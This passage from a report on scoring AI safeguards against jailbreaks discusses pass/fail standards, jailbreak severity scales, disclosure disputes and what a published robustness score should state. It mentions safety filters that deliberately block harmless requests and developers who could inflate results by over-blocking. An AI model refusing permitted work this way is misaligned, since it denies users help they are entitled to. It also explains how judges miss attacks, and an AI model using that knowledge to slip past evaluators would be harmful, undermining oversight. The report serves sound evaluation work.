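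A standard that every secure model passes is less vulnerable to preparation than an ordinary score, because a fail still shows that a model is insecure, however much its developers have prepared. Suppose that half of all models are secure, and that 40% of the insecure ones also pass because their weaknesses are outside the test. A model that passes then has a 71% chance of being secure. If the developers of insecure models study the test and 80% of those models pass, that chance falls to 56%.

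The argument works only if the judge rarely fails a secure model by mistake. FAR.AI's judge is unlikely to do so, because even its highest false-alarm rate, in chemistry, was 7.6%.

Some developers may also stop improving their models once they meet a minimum standard. The standard has to change as attacks and defences do, so a model that passed one version could fail the next without becoming weaker. Buyers therefore need to know which version a model met.

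*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (2026), from the research organisation GovAI, recommends narrower claims, with separate results for each major way a developer offers a model, because safeguards may differ between platforms or customers. Developers should also break the results down by type of biological risk, report how easily people can bypass the safeguards, and explain how they reassess them after new findings. The paper also recommends stronger safeguards for models that give more help with biological weapons, and special access for vetted scientists.

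The report also recommends that developers publish how often their safeguards block harmless requests. Without that figure, a developer could improve its results by blocking more of everything. Anthropic, for example, says that the cybersecurity filters for Claude Fable 5 deliberately block some harmless and low-risk requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and that it widened this safety margin for Fable 5. That may be a reasonable choice, but it makes the model less useful to some users.

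The GovAI report also outlines how to combine several kinds of evidence into overall "safeguard levels". These could show whether a product's protection is adequate against a particular type of attacker, which would be more useful than a comparison with other products. But an overall level could hide a weakness, as an average does, unless developers also published the separate results.

### Rating one jailbreak at a time

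Severity ratings apply to a single jailbreak instead of a whole system. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a scale modelled on CVSS, the standard system for rating software flaws. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), the scale rates a jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use.

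Anthropic had published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks in early July, which Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, described as a way for companies and governments to discuss the risks. It has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on four questions:

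- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- How many different targets or kinds of attack does it work for?
- How much effort and skill does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker find or obtain it?

The scores for the four questions add up to a provisional level, except that a jailbreak gets a 0 if the answer to the first question is that the attacker gains nothing. A low score on one question can offset a high score on another, so a very dangerous jailbreak might get a modest total because few people could find it. Anthropic therefore lets assessors raise, but not lower, the provisional level, for example when a jailbreak has revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software.

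Anthropic's example shows why a rating needs a date. Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have received a high rating. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw today would get a 0, because every security scanner can now detect it.

This is a sensible way to measure added danger, but it can be misleading about safeguards. A jailbreak's rating could fall because a competitor released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, even though the developer fixed nothing. Anyone judging a developer's safeguards should check both the current rating and whether the jailbreak still works.

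It also matters who assigns the rating. According to Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, AI companies listen to outside researchers who report jailbreaks, but they dispute how severe the problems are, decide for themselves when to fix them and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which reports jailbreaks to these companies, so this is one side's view of the disputes. With a shared scale, the two sides would at least have to say which of the four questions they disagree about, though this wouldn't settle the dispute if the developer still had the final decision.

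### What a published score should state

Some groups have drawn up rules for reporting AI tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies to develop STREAM, a standard for what developers should disclose about tests of dangerous capabilities, starting with chemistry and biology. SecureBio follows the AEF-1 standard, which it developed with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio tests models in a form as close as possible to the one customers will use, and also asks for versions without safeguards, to see what the model could do for someone who got past them. Readers need to know which version a result describes.

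For a score that measures resistance to attack, six items would cover most of the problems described so far. The table fills in these items for two of the 2026 scores.

| Item | What to state | AI Security Leaderboard | Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Methods, knowledge, and whether the attacker adapts | Static jailbreaks built from 67 blocks; the attacker sees only the replies | Eleven known jailbreaks in single messages; no adaptation |
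| Budget | Number of attempts, or time and money spent | 1,500 jailbreaks per model, tested in stages | 264 requests, sent plain and with jailbreaks |
| Date | When the test took place, and on which version of the system | Weeks of 29 June and 13 July 2026 | Published October 2026 |
| Judge error | Share of successes missed and of safe responses wrongly flagged | 23.6% and 2.3% | 16.4% and 37.9% |
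| Secrecy | What is public, and who has seen the rest | Kinds of attack public; details available to some groups on request | Attacks and judge withheld; authorised reviewers may see them |
| Expiry | When or why the result stops being valid | Updates planned as new models appear | Version 1.1 planned |

A planned update doesn't replace an expiry date, because the old result may stay in sales material after the new one appears. Artificial Analysis handles part of this problem well. In its launch article for the Safety Index, it states that the results are as of launch and directs readers to a separate page for current ones.

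A good result should expire after a fixed period, and sooner if the developer changes the system, the test leaks or someone publishes a stronger attack. That period depends on how quickly attackers improve, so publishers would have to estimate it at first and adjust it when they repeat their tests. A confirmed failure doesn't need an expiry date because it remains true of the version tested, and a developer who has repaired the weakness can ask for a new test.

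A statement with all six items can still be short. For Claude Fable 5, with an expiry date chosen for illustration, it might read:

*In the week of 13 July 2026, none of 1,500 static jailbreaks worked on 75% of the requests in any of five weapons and cyber domains. The judge missed about a quarter of successful attacks in a validation sample and wrongly flagged 2% of other responses. The test did not include adaptive attackers. The kinds of attack are public, and developers can ask for the details. This result expires on 13 January 2027, or earlier if Anthropic changes the model or its safeguards.*
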